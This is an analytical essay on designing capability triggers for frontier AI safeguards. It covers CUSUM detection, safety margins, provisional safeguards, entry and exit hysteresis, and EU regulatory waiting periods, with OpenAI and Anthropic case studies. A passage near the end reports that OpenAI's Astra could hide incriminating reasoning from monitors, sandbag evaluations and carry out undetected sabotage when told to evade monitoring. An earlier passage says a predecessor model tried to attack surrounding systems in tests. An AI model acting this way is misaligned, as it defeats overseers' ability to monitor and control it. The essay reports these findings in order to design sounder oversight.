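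If the distributions are uncertain, a developer can design the CUSUM for the hardest case it considers plausible. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) shows that, under certain conditions, this design gives the best worst-case performance. Its delay is longer than that of a rule built for the true distributions, but the ratio of the two delays is bounded when false alarms are rare.

### A two-speed rule

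A single-score rule is best at catching large jumps and a CUSUM is best at catching small, lasting changes, so factories often run both. A developer can combine them in a two-speed rule, where one extreme score fires the trigger at once but moderate scores have to accumulate.

In the running example, the trigger could be set to fire at any single score of 66 or more, or when the CUSUM total passes 11.7. At a true capability of 57, a score of 66 or more is a three-sigma event, expected about once in 740 tests. Adding the single-score rule to the CUSUM therefore shortens the average interval between false alarms from 300 tests to no less than about 213, or nearly 18 years of monthly testing.

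| What happens | Fast part: one score of 66 or more | Slow part: CUSUM total above 11.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jumps from 57 to 69 | 84% chance of firing at the first test | 35% chance at the first test, 99% by the second |
| Capability rises from 57 to 60 and stays there | Takes 44 tests on average | Takes about 8 tests on average |
| Capability is 57 and one unlucky score is 63 | Doesn't fire | Gains 4.5 points, which later scores tend to cancel in about three months |
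| Capability is 57 and a faulty test gives 68 | Fires falsely | Gains 9.5 points but doesn't fire if the total was near zero |
| The test scores 5 points too low every month | Fires late | Fires late |

The main drawback of the fast part is that the faulty score of 68 triggers it. A developer can limit the effect of a false trigger by checking the score for errors after the trigger fires, while the safeguards are in place. Neither part corrects the bias in the last row.

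### Averaging for stability: the US ozone standard

Regulators sometimes average a measurement to keep decisions from flipping back and forth. To judge whether an area meets the national ozone standard, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes the fourth-highest daily reading from each year and averages these over three years. Each daily reading is the day's highest eight-hour average. When revising the standard, EPA (2015) explained that repeated shifts in and out of compliance because of unusual weather could disrupt an area's pollution-control programmes and so leave people less protected. It called stability a "legitimate, but secondary consideration" after health.

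That stability comes mainly from using a less extreme measure in each year, rather than from the three-year average. EPA (1997), the rule that introduced the current form, explains that the previous standard also used three years of data but was still unstable. It allowed an average of one day a year above the limit, so in effect the fourth-highest reading in three years decided the outcome, and a few days of extreme weather could change it.

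The EPA's old standard also counted a day barely above the limit the same as a day far above it, as a persistence rule does, even though higher concentrations do more harm. The new standard uses the actual concentrations, much as a CUSUM uses the actual scores.

Averaging over three years causes delay. Suppose an area's fourth-highest reading is 66 parts per billion every year, then rises to 75 and stays there. The average is 69 after the first year at 75, which still meets the 2015 limit of 70, and reaches 72 only after the second. The three-year standard governs long-term programmes, but people with asthma can't wait that long, so the EPA has also used a daily index to warn the public in the meantime. In 1997 it considered adding forecasts, because by the time officials could report an eight-hour average, most of the day's exposure would already have happened.

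A developer should be careful about copying the slow part of the EPA's ozone standard. Ozone levels rise and fall with the weather, so a bad summer can be a poor guide to the next one, but a model's capability doesn't vary in this way. If the developer also ignored the three highest results each year, as the EPA does with ozone readings, it could discard the only tests in which someone had found the right way to prompt the model.

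The EPA accounted for its filter when it chose the limit. Some commenters objected that the fourth-highest form permits three days a year above the standard. The EPA replied that its health risk estimates already included those days, because it had calculated the estimates for air that just met the standard in that form. A developer that adds a filter should likewise recalculate its threshold, because a threshold chosen for single scores will trigger too late when applied to a four-month average.

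### Where the formulas fail

The calculations so far assume that the errors in successive scores are independent. If each error tends to resemble the last, a run of high scores is weaker evidence than it looks. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed to give one false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38 when the correlation between successive readings is 0.5.

Reusing the same test questions every month has a similar effect, because much of the error is then the same each time. If the questions happened to raise a model's scores by 3 points, a model at 57 would score like one at 60, and three scores in a row would reach the threshold after 14 tests on average instead of 296. Engineers usually model the correlation and apply the CUSUM to the residuals, but that requires a long record from a stable period, which a developer of fast-changing models rarely has. Writing new questions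 is more practical.

Noise can also grow over time. In Bourazas's example, doubling the standard deviation cuts the interval between false alarms from 200 readings to about 15, even though the average level stays the same. A trigger based on METR's time horizons could easily have this problem, because their error bars widen as models outgrow the available tasks.

Irregular testing causes a different problem, because the formulas measure time in number of tests, but months usually matter more for a policy. At the six-month interval that Anthropic adopted in 2024, a four-test average would lag by nine months, or 18 points at the running example's pace. Testing more often shortens the lag but makes false alarms more frequent. A rate of one false alarm every 300 tests is one every 25 years with monthly tests, but one in less than six years with weekly tests.

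An exponential average can adjust for the gaps between tests. To discount old scores at the same rate per month, a developer would give the newest score a weight of 1 − 0.6^*g* after a gap of *g* months, which is 0.4 after one month, 0.78 after three and 0.95 after six. A developer that tests only every six months therefore gets very little noise reduction from its old scores unless it accepts a long lag. For other rules, Knoth (2024) provides free software in *Statistical Process Control* for calculating run lengths, including when the average level drifts instead of jumping.

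The lag formulas also assume that capability climbs steadily, but it can jump when one model replaces another. Suppose a developer replaces a model at 50 with one at 62. Even without noise, the four-month average reads 53, 56, 59 and then 62, so a dangerous model appears safe for three months. The exponential average also takes four months, reading 54.8, 57.7, 59.4 and 60.4. The old model's scores contain almost no information about the new one, so including them in the average only hides the change.

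A developer should therefore restart its filter with every new model and average only scores from that model. Few scores are available at first, so the developer has to reduce noise within the first round of testing by using more questions and several checkpoints from the end of training. Averaging across questions and checkpoints adds no delay beyond the time needed to run the tests.

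## Covering the delay with early alerts and provisional safeguards

A developer that can't eliminate the delay in its trigger can start responding earlier, at an alert threshold below the danger level. The safety margin between the two must be large enough that the safeguards are working by the time capability reaches the danger level. A developer can also shorten the delay by putting quick, provisional safeguards in place before it is sure it needs them.

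### Calculating the safety margin

Capability keeps rising while the developer waits for the next test, while the filter catches up, while managers decide what to do, and while engineers install the safeguards. Noise can also make the reading too low at the moment it matters. The margin has to cover all of this:

safety margin = growth rate × (test interval + filter lag + decision time + installation time) + *z* × noise

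Here *z* depends on how reliably the alert must fire. It is 1.645 for 95% detection and 2.33 for 99%.

In the running example, capability rises by 2 points a month toward a danger level of 60, and single scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose the developer tests monthly, takes one month to decide and needs three months to install the safeguards. It has to start deciding four months before capability reaches 60, and its last test before that deadline could come up to a month earlier, when true capability could be as low as 50. For a model at 50 to have a 95% chance of triggering the alert, the threshold must be 1.645 × 3 = 4.9 points lower, at about 45.

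The table repeats the calculation for several filters and for a single score from the 1,600-question test described earlier, which has a standard error of 2.1 points.

| Reading | Growth during the delay | Allowance for noise | Safety margin | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 10.0 | 4.9 | 14.9 | 45.1 |
| Two-month average | 11.0 | 3.5 | 14.5 | 45.5 |
| Four-month average | 13.0 | 2.5 | 15.5 | 44.5 |
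| Nine-month average | 18.0 | 1.6 | 19.6 | 40.4 |
| One score, 1,600 questions | 10.0 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 46.5 |

The four-month average halves the noise, but the alert threshold stays near 45 because the added lag offsets the benefit. Adding questions shrinks the margin more than any of the averages does, because it adds no lag. Faster installation would help even more. If the developer built its safeguards in advance and could install them in one month instead of three, the margin would shrink by 4 points.

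### When smoothing shrinks the margin

A filter adds growth rate × lag to the margin and removes *z* × the reduction in noise. Smoothing therefore shrinks the margin only if

growth rate × lag < *z* × (noise before filtering − noise after filtering)

The other delays are the same with or without smoothing, so how quickly managers act doesn't affect whether a developer should smooth. The four-month average adds 1.5 months of lag and removes 1.5 points of noise, so it leaves the margin unchanged when capability grows by about 1.65 points a month. Growth in the example is slightly faster, so the average makes the margin slightly larger. The break-even growth rate is 2.9 points a month for a two-month average and 0.8 for a nine-month average. Requiring 99% detection would raise the four-month rate to 2.3, and smoothing would then reduce the margin slightly.

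The margin formula accounts for late alerts but not false ones, which need a separate calculation. If progress stalls at 40, far enough below the danger level that no response is due, a single-score alert at 45.1 has a 43% chance of firing within a year of monthly tests. An alert at 44.5 on a four-month average has about a 1% chance. Smoothing can therefore be worthwhile even when it leaves the margin unchanged, if a stall is plausible and false alarms would do serious harm.

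That comparison somewhat understates the single-score rule's detection rate, because the formula counts only the last test that leaves enough time. Earlier tests can also raise the alert, and their errors are independent, so the rule detects the danger in time in about 99.8% of cases. Successive four-month averages share most of their scores, so their detection rate stays close to 95%. The developer could raise the single-score threshold to about 47.5 and still get 95% detection, which would cut the chance of a false alarm during a year's stall from 43% to 7%.

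### When growth speeds up

The formula uses the growth rate over the coming months, which nobody knows yet. If capability starts rising by 4 points a month instead of 2, the single-score margin should be 25 points instead of 15. A developer that left its alert at 45 would then have about a 5% chance of getting the alert in time if its tests fell at the worst moments. The fastest plausible growth rate is therefore a safer choice than the average of recent years, although it makes the alert come earlier than needed if growth turns out to be slow.

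Real scores have risen much faster than in the example. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, a rise of about 16 points a month. At that pace, a five-month delay would require an alert threshold 82 points below the danger level. If the danger level were 76, the threshold would have to be below zero. The two scores came from different models and percentages don't rise steadily, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that scores can go from reassuring to alarming in less time than a response takes.

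In December 2025, OpenAI addressed this delay by preparing without waiting for an alert. It planned and evaluated as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says it deployed the first model it treated as High only two months later, in February 2026.

For an indicator that grows by doubling, a delay multiplies capability instead of adding points:

growth during the delay = 2^(delay / doubling time)

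Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 during a three-month delay, 2.6 during the five-month delay in the running example, and 3.2 during a six-month delay.

The allowance for noise is also a multiplier. METR's 95% intervals often extend a factor of two above and below the estimate, so 95% detection requires a factor of about 1.8. Multiplying 2.6 by 1.8 gives 4.7, so a developer whose danger level is a 40-hour horizon would need an alert at about eight and a half hours. Averaging repeated estimates wouldn't reduce the noise much, because they share the same tasks.

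### The buffers companies have stated

The earliest policies measured the interval between tests partly in computing power. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as additional computing power. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the training that adapts a finished model.

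A testing interval based on compute gets shorter when development speeds up. If a developer must test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, one whose effective compute grows fourfold a year would test annually, while one whose effective compute grows sixteenfold a year would test every six months. Capability should rise by a similar amount between tests in both cases, so the part of the margin that covers this rise can stay fixed. But managers and engineers still need the same number of months to respond, so the rest of the margin has to widen as progress speeds up.

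The calendar limits covered improvements from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which can make models more capable with little compute. By version 2.2 of its policy, in May 2025, Anthropic required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of such improvements. It used calendar time for the improvements because it could not measure their effect precisely. It also aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

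If the developer in the running example followed that timetable, with tests every six months, one month to decide and three to install, its margin would be 2 × 10 + 4.9, or about 25 points, and the alert would have to be at 35. Version 2.2 also let Anthropic slow the growth instead of widening the margin. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stricter safeguards were ready.

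Both companies later moved away from these schedules. Anthropic's current policy centres on Risk Reports every three to six months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced fixed intervals with a promise to test the company's most powerful models "regularly", as well as any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. The company could also test more often, or move its alert threshold, if progress was outrunning the safety buffer. That flexibility is useful when growth is unpredictable, but outsiders can no longer check whether a test is overdue.

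Google DeepMind has described its buffer by purpose rather than size. Under both versions, as in its current framework, an alert should fire if a model might reach the danger level before the next evaluation. This covers the time between tests but not the time needed to make decisions and install safeguards. In the running example, allowing only for the test interval and noise would put the alert at 53, and the safeguards would be ready about half a month late on average.

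A pause can make up for a margin that is too small, because outside attackers can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said that if safeguards weren't ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, it said only that its response plan "may involve" a pause. According to Flynn and colleagues, Google also applies safeguards as a standard part of development, before models reach its danger levels.

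### Acting first and confirming later

Installing every safeguard may take months, but some protective measures take only days. A developer can apply these as soon as one score looks dangerous, then run more tests while they are in place. This way, a dangerous model isn't left unprotected during the extra testing, though a false alarm will lead to some unnecessary protection.

In the running example, suppose a single high score automatically starts provisional safeguards that take half a month to install and work as well as the permanent ones. The margin falls to 2 × 1.5 + 4.9 = 7.9 points, so the alert can move up from 45 to 52. The developer can then use a four-month average or a persistence rule to confirm the result. But it still has to start work on the permanent safeguards early enough, unless the provisional ones can stay in place until those are ready.

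Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave examples of quick interim measures: blocking some responses, switching to a less capable model for a dangerous subject, making automated monitoring more sensitive, or storing the model's weights on an isolated network. They had to provide the same level of assurance as the full safeguards. If none did, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if it couldn't secure the weights, delete them.

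The policy also required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, or else act as though the model had passed it. In the running example, a simple version of this rule would activate safeguards unless the developer could be 95% confident that capability was below 60, which means at any score of 55 or more. This allows for noise but not for growth during the delay, so Anthropic also had to forecast how much further training and better prompting might improve the results before the next full round of tests.

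### OpenAI's Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI used this approach for Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion within days of the test results.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Because a model this capable could do damage before release, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for deployment.

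OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and better protection of the model's weights. The company also extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

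Some of OpenAI's pauses had a different cause. After the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models to strengthen its research systems. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. An auditor should count this two-week pause as a response to an incident, not as evidence that the capability trigger worked.

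The conditions for restarting depended on the type of work. OpenAI required ordinary research jobs to move to the new, more secure environments, and it moved safety and alignment research first. On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training and tests to study the model's behaviour, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it behaved as intended and accepted human oversight.

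OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical. Restarting before the final rating was reasonable because the new requirements assumed that Astra might be Critical. Waiting for a reassuring capability score would have made less sense, since more training was likely to make the model more capable.

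The confirmation relied on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks that use known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

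OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and initially limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. By acting provisionally, OpenAI avoided running Astra under its older controls for the 25 days it needed for confirmation. The main danger during such a wait is leaving the existing model unprotected, even if its capability doesn't grow.

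But the alert gave OpenAI no lead time. If Astra had Critical capability on 1 September, it probably already had that capability on 7 August, and perhaps earlier, while OpenAI was still using it under weaker controls. OpenAI's public warnings for its two previous thresholds came earlier, but both gave much less lead time than the five months in the running example.

| Threshold | First public warning | First model treated as reaching it | Lead time |
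|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | June 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | About one month |
| High, cybersecurity | December 2025 | A model deployed in February 2026 | About two months |
| Critical, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | Astra itself | None |

OpenAI may have started preparing before these public warnings, but it had less to work from in the Critical case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in April 2025 that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical thresholds, and OpenAI was still defining stronger security requirements in August 2026. A developer that specifies and tests these measures before an alert can install them sooner afterward.

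OpenAI also published no numerical standard for how much evidence of alignment it needed to restart the large run. It later reported that Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in tests built to tempt it, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment. Despite this large improvement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Without a standard set in advance, an auditor can't tell whether the evidence met the company's requirements or the company settled for the evidence it had.

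### Anthropic's precautionary activation

Anthropic began preparing its stricter ASL-3 safeguards before it had a model that seemed to need them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the biological weapons threshold to do without them, but had improved on some related tasks. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to use the safeguards for its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet shown that the model needed them. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start learning from their use.

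The next model was Claude Opus 4, whose mixed test results left its status uncertain. Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. Decision time in the margin formula is therefore longest when the developer has the least room for delay. Because Anthropic had already prepared the safeguards, it could release Opus 4 with them and continue the evaluation afterwards.

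Anthropic had more time to prepare with Opus 4 than OpenAI had with Astra. Anthropic began its work one model ahead, while OpenAI discovered the possible problem in a model it was already using internally. Anthropic applied the precaution only to Opus 4, because it judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, had not come close to the threshold.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have used its option to remove or adjust the safeguards for Opus 4. Its announcement has no later note saying that it withdrew them, and it set no deadline for deciding whether the model needed them. Once Anthropic had built the safeguards, removing them from one model would probably have saved little, since it expected future models to need them anyway. A provisional measure with no review date can become permanent, and whether that is a problem depends on the rules for lifting stricter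 safeguards.

OpenAI has also kept a precautionary rating for biology for more than a year. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of its four tests for High capability, but two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI therefore took the precaution of treating Astra as High, and said that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

One of the three results depended on an allowance for bias. Astra correctly answered 63% of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold, but refused to answer many of the others. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%. A developer can use this kind of upper estimate when the size of a bias is unknown, because a larger allowance for random noise wouldn't account for the bias.

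### What provisional safeguards cost

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used to generate their output, though the figure varied widely between tasks. It also reported that the new security requirements had caused great cost and delay to its research, but gave no total. For ASL-3, Anthropic expected a moderate increase in computing costs and expected some requests to be wrongly blocked, mostly on a narrow range of subjects. Vetted customers with legitimate reasons could get exemptions.

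Safeguards can also burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but tasks running through OpenAI's API would stop. Defenders looking for flaws in their own software are especially likely to trigger the filters, so safeguards imposed after a false alarm about a model can leave that software less secure.

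These costs are still much lower than those of halting all development, so the cost-ratio rule supports acting on weaker evidence. In the running example, the threshold for a single score is 55 if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm that triggers full safeguards. Provisional safeguards that protect equally well at a fifth of the cost lower that threshold to 53, before any allowance for delay.

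The assumption that they protect equally well is the weak point. OpenAI relied partly on monitoring Astra's written reasoning, but found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules without being told to. Even so, a developer shouldn't rely on monitoring alone while it confirms a high score, because the capability that makes the safeguards necessary may also help a model get around them.

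OpenAI's monitoring rules also apply the principle of acting before the evidence is conclusive, but on a much shorter timescale. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A developer could apply the same rule to a high capability score by giving staff a few days to check for faults, then automatically applying provisional safeguards if the checks are inconclusive.

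## Setting separate rules for entering and leaving stricter safeguards

A developer that adopts safeguards before it is sure it needs them will sometimes want to remove them later. If it removes them as soon as its entry condition no longer holds, noise in the indicator can make it repeatedly drop and reinstate them, so it needs a separate exit condition that is harder to meet.

### Two thresholds instead of one

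Electronics engineers have used separate thresholds since the 1930s. In 1934, according to All About Circuits, Otto Schmitt used vacuum tubes to build a circuit that imitated a nerve. The circuit, now called a Schmitt trigger, switches on at one voltage and switches off only when the voltage falls to a lower level.

A Schmitt trigger has two thresholds, and between them it stays in whichever state it was in. If it turns on at 3 volts and off at 2, and receives 2.9, 3.1, 2.8, 3.2, 2.4 and 1.9 volts in turn, it switches on at 3.1 and off at 1.9. A circuit with a single threshold at 3 volts would switch four times on the same inputs.

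Applying this to the running example requires an indicator that can fall. Suppose the scale from 0 to 100 now measures how badly a model misbehaves in tests, which retraining can reduce. The developer still tests monthly, the noise is still 3 points and the danger level is still 60. For a true level that stays constant, the table compares a single threshold at 60 with a rule that adds safeguards at 60 and removes them only below 54.

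| True level | Switches a year, one threshold | Switches a year, two thresholds | Time under safeguards, one threshold | Time under safeguards, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| 57 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 16% | 50% |
| 60 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 50% | 96% |
| 63 | 3.2 | 0.03 | 84% | 99.8% |

With one threshold, a model at exactly 60 moves into or out of the stricter safeguards about six times a year, because each score is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. With two thresholds, it moves about once every two years and has the safeguards 96% of the time instead of half the time. The drawback is that models that don't need the safeguards also have them more often. This effect is greatest for a model at 57, which has them half the time instead of a sixth of the time.

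The gap between the entry and exit thresholds has to be wide compared with the noise. When the true level is midway between the thresholds, a 3-point gap gives 3.7 switches a year, a 6-point gap 1.9 and a 12-point gap 0.3.

A persistence rule is less risky for leaving stricter safeguards than for entering them, because the safeguards stay on during the wait. If the developer removes them only after two scores in a row below 54, a model at 57 keeps them for 46 months on average instead of six. The extra wait is short when misbehaviour has really fallen, so a model that retraining has brought down to 50 keeps its safeguards for 2.3 months instead of 1.1.

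A minimum stay achieves less by itself. With a single threshold at 60 and a six-month minimum stay, a model at 60 still switches 2.7 times a year and spends 22% of its time without safeguards. The developer still uses one noisy score to decide whether to remove them.

### What control theory adds

Control engineers sometimes have to run a machine without knowing exactly how it behaves. They can prepare several controllers, each designed for a different possibility, and have a supervising program switch to the one whose model has been predicting the machine's behavior best. But switching too quickly can make the machine's movements grow without limit, even if each controller would keep it stable by itself.

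Engineers already knew that a long enough minimum stay, which they call dwell time, prevents this. In 1999, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that for linear systems the stays only need to be long enough on average. Their condition is

number of switches in any period ≤ N₀ + (length of the period / τ)

Here τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for short bursts of switching. If N₀ is 2 and τ is six months, the system may switch up to four times in a year and up to 22 times in ten years.

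The proof uses a quantity similar to energy, which shrinks steadily between switches and can grow by at most a fixed factor at each switch. If the quantity halves every three months between switches and can at most double at each switch, it shrinks overall when switches are more than three months apart on average.

Hespanha and Morse also showed that hysteresis can make switching slow enough. Their supervisor keeps the current controller until its error measure is at least 1 + *h* times that of the best alternative. The guaranteed average time between switches is proportional to log(1 + *h*), so raising *h* from 10% to 50% roughly quadruples it. Earlier proofs relied on showing that switching eventually stops, which rarely happens when readings are noisy.

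A minimum stay can also be dangerous. Hespanha and Morse point out that a nonlinear system can run out of control while the supervisor has to wait before changing controllers. A safety policy should therefore apply a minimum stay only to the stricter state, so that a developer that has removed its stricter safeguards can restore them at any time.

Later work shows that the guarantees can fail. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, give a stability condition for systems with delayed information and delayed switching. It requires a long enough average stay and also limits the length of the delays. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample in which a length of stay that is safe as a strict minimum may not be safe as an average, so one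 long stay in such a system doesn't necessarily make up for a short one.

All of these results concern systems that recover from disturbances if left in any one mode for long enough. But the longer a dangerous model goes without safeguards, the greater the chance of theft or misuse, and nobody can take back stolen weights. A policy that never switched would easily meet the average-stay condition, even if it left a dangerous model unprotected for years. A developer can therefore use control theory to justify avoiding rapid switching, but not to show that a safety policy is safe.

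### Why a gap makes sense even with a perfect test

If changing state is expensive, a gap between the thresholds is worthwhile even without noise. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, analysed a firm that can start or stop production while the price of its product moves at random. The firm can't recover the cost of starting or the cost of stopping.

Suppose production costs 100 a month, starting costs 1,000, stopping costs 500 and interest is 1% a month. A firm that expected the price never to change would start above 110, which covers its running costs and the interest on the starting cost. It would stop below 95, because continuing at a small loss is cheaper than paying to stop. Dixit showed that when the price is uncertain, the firm should wait for a price above 110 before starting and below 95 before stopping, because the price may soon reverse and the firm would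 then regret having paid to switch. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, notes that real firms do hold off investing until prices are well above long-run average cost, and that they put up with losses for long periods before closing.

A simplified version of the problem shows what determines the width of the gap. Assume that a model's true level of misbehaviour moves up and down at random, with a typical change of σ points in a month. At some break-even level, the safeguards are just worth their cost, and being in the wrong state costs 1 unit a month for every point the true level is from break-even. If each switch costs *K* units and interest is negligible, the best gap is

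gap = 2 × (1.5 × *K* × σ²)^(1/3)

With σ = 2 and *K* = 4.5, the gap is 6 points, the same as in the table above. Because the gap grows with the cube root of the switching cost, multiplying that cost by eight only doubles the gap, and dividing it by a thousand still leaves a tenth of the gap. This fits Dixit's finding that even small switching costs produce significant hysteresis. Faster random movement also widens the gap.

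Some safeguards are harder to switch than others. Staff can turn a filter on or off by changing a setting, so it needs only a narrow gap between the thresholds for entry and exit. Moving a model to an isolated network may take weeks of engineering, so a developer should be slower to undo it.

But a developer shouldn't delay stricter safeguards the way Dixit's firm delays starting. The firm only loses some profit by waiting, while a developer that waits may let someone steal a dangerous model. The developer should set its entry threshold by weighing false alarms against late ones, and create the gap between the two thresholds by lowering the exit threshold.

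The right exit threshold also depends on what the decision-maker gives up by leaving. In *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, Weeds (1999) studied firms with unpredictable research projects and found that they may do best to abandon a project earlier than the standard rule suggests, sometimes while it still has positive expected profits. A developer therefore has to work out what it would give up by leaving stricter safeguards before applying Dixit's conclusion about late exits.

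### The EU's rules for large platforms

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, uses the same threshold for entry and exit but requires a longer wait to leave. Online platforms and search engines must report, at least twice a year, their average monthly users over the past six months (Council of the European Union, 2022). The European Commission designates a service as "very large" when it reaches 45 million EU users, or about 10% of the population, which brings extra duties such as risk assessments and independent audits. The Commission ends the designation only after the service has stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The extra duties start or stop four months after the Commission notifies the company.

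Suppose a platform's monthly users jump from 40 million to 50 million. Its six-month average reaches 45 million after three months, so the extra duties can begin after seven months. If its users then fall back to 40 million, the average drops below the threshold after four months, but the platform keeps its duties for at least 16 months after the fall. Neither the seven months nor the 16 includes the time the Commission takes to decide.

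The threshold itself has a deadband. The Commission adjusts it only when the EU's population has changed by at least 5%, so small population changes can't move a platform in or out.

By November 2025 the European Commission had made 25 designations and ended one, according to its *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). That one was Stripchat's, an adult video site designated in December 2023. The Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA* explains that Stripchat asked for its designation to end, and that the Commission found the site had been below the threshold for a full year. The Commission ended the designation on 27 May 2025, and the extra duties stopped four months later, 21 months after Stripchat was designated.

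After its designation ended, Stripchat still had the general duties that apply to smaller platforms, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*. The Commission opened formal proceedings against Stripchat on the day it ended the designation and issued preliminary findings in March 2026, according to the Commission's list of designated services.

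Stripchat's operator also asked EU judges to annul the original designation, arguing from new data on user numbers that the platform should never have been in the category (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). An exit rule should treat a claim that the indicator has fallen since entry separately from a claim that the original reading was wrong.

The European Commission also doesn't have to accept a company's own figures. According to heise online's *Digital Services Act*, Pornhub, XVideos, XNXX and Stripchat all reported sharp falls in users after they were designated, and only XNXX's figures were still above the threshold. Yet in November 2026 the Commission still listed Pornhub, because it had itself found that the site had more than 45 million users.

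The one-year wait matters most for services near the threshold. The same list shows XNXX with 45 million users and Roblox with 46.6 million, so a small drop in users over six months could take either below the threshold. Without the wait, they might enter and leave the category every few reports.

The law imposes its stricter duties more slowly than an AI safety rule should. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services* reports that the extra duties take effect by January 2027. ChatGPT has 159.1 million EU users according to the Commission's list, three and a half times the threshold. Platforms need time to prepare audits, and the harms the law addresses mostly build up gradually, but leaving a dangerous AI model without protections against theft for four months could be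 much more serious.

### The EU AI Act's waiting period

The EU AI Act sets conditions for providers asking to leave its stricter rules. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text in force since July 2026, requires the provider to wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

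The waiting period stops a provider from retesting a model until it scores low enough by chance. Suppose a model's true level is 60 and one score below 54 is enough to remove the safeguards. Each test then has a 2.3% chance of removing them by mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 4.5% with two tests, 24% with monthly tests and 70% with weekly ones.

The requirement for new reasons is an even better protection, because rerunning the same test wouldn't normally count as a new reason. It is less clear whether a flaw in the original evidence counts if the provider discovers it only after the designation. It should, because otherwise a model could stay designated because of a test known to be flawed.

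This right to ask for reassessment applies only to models that the Commission designates in this way. A provider whose model meets the Act's standard for high-impact capabilities, for example by passing the threshold for computing power, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue in that notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. An exit rule based on a falling reading would make little sense for the computing-power threshold, because the computing power used to train a model can't go down.

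### California's Covid-19 tiers

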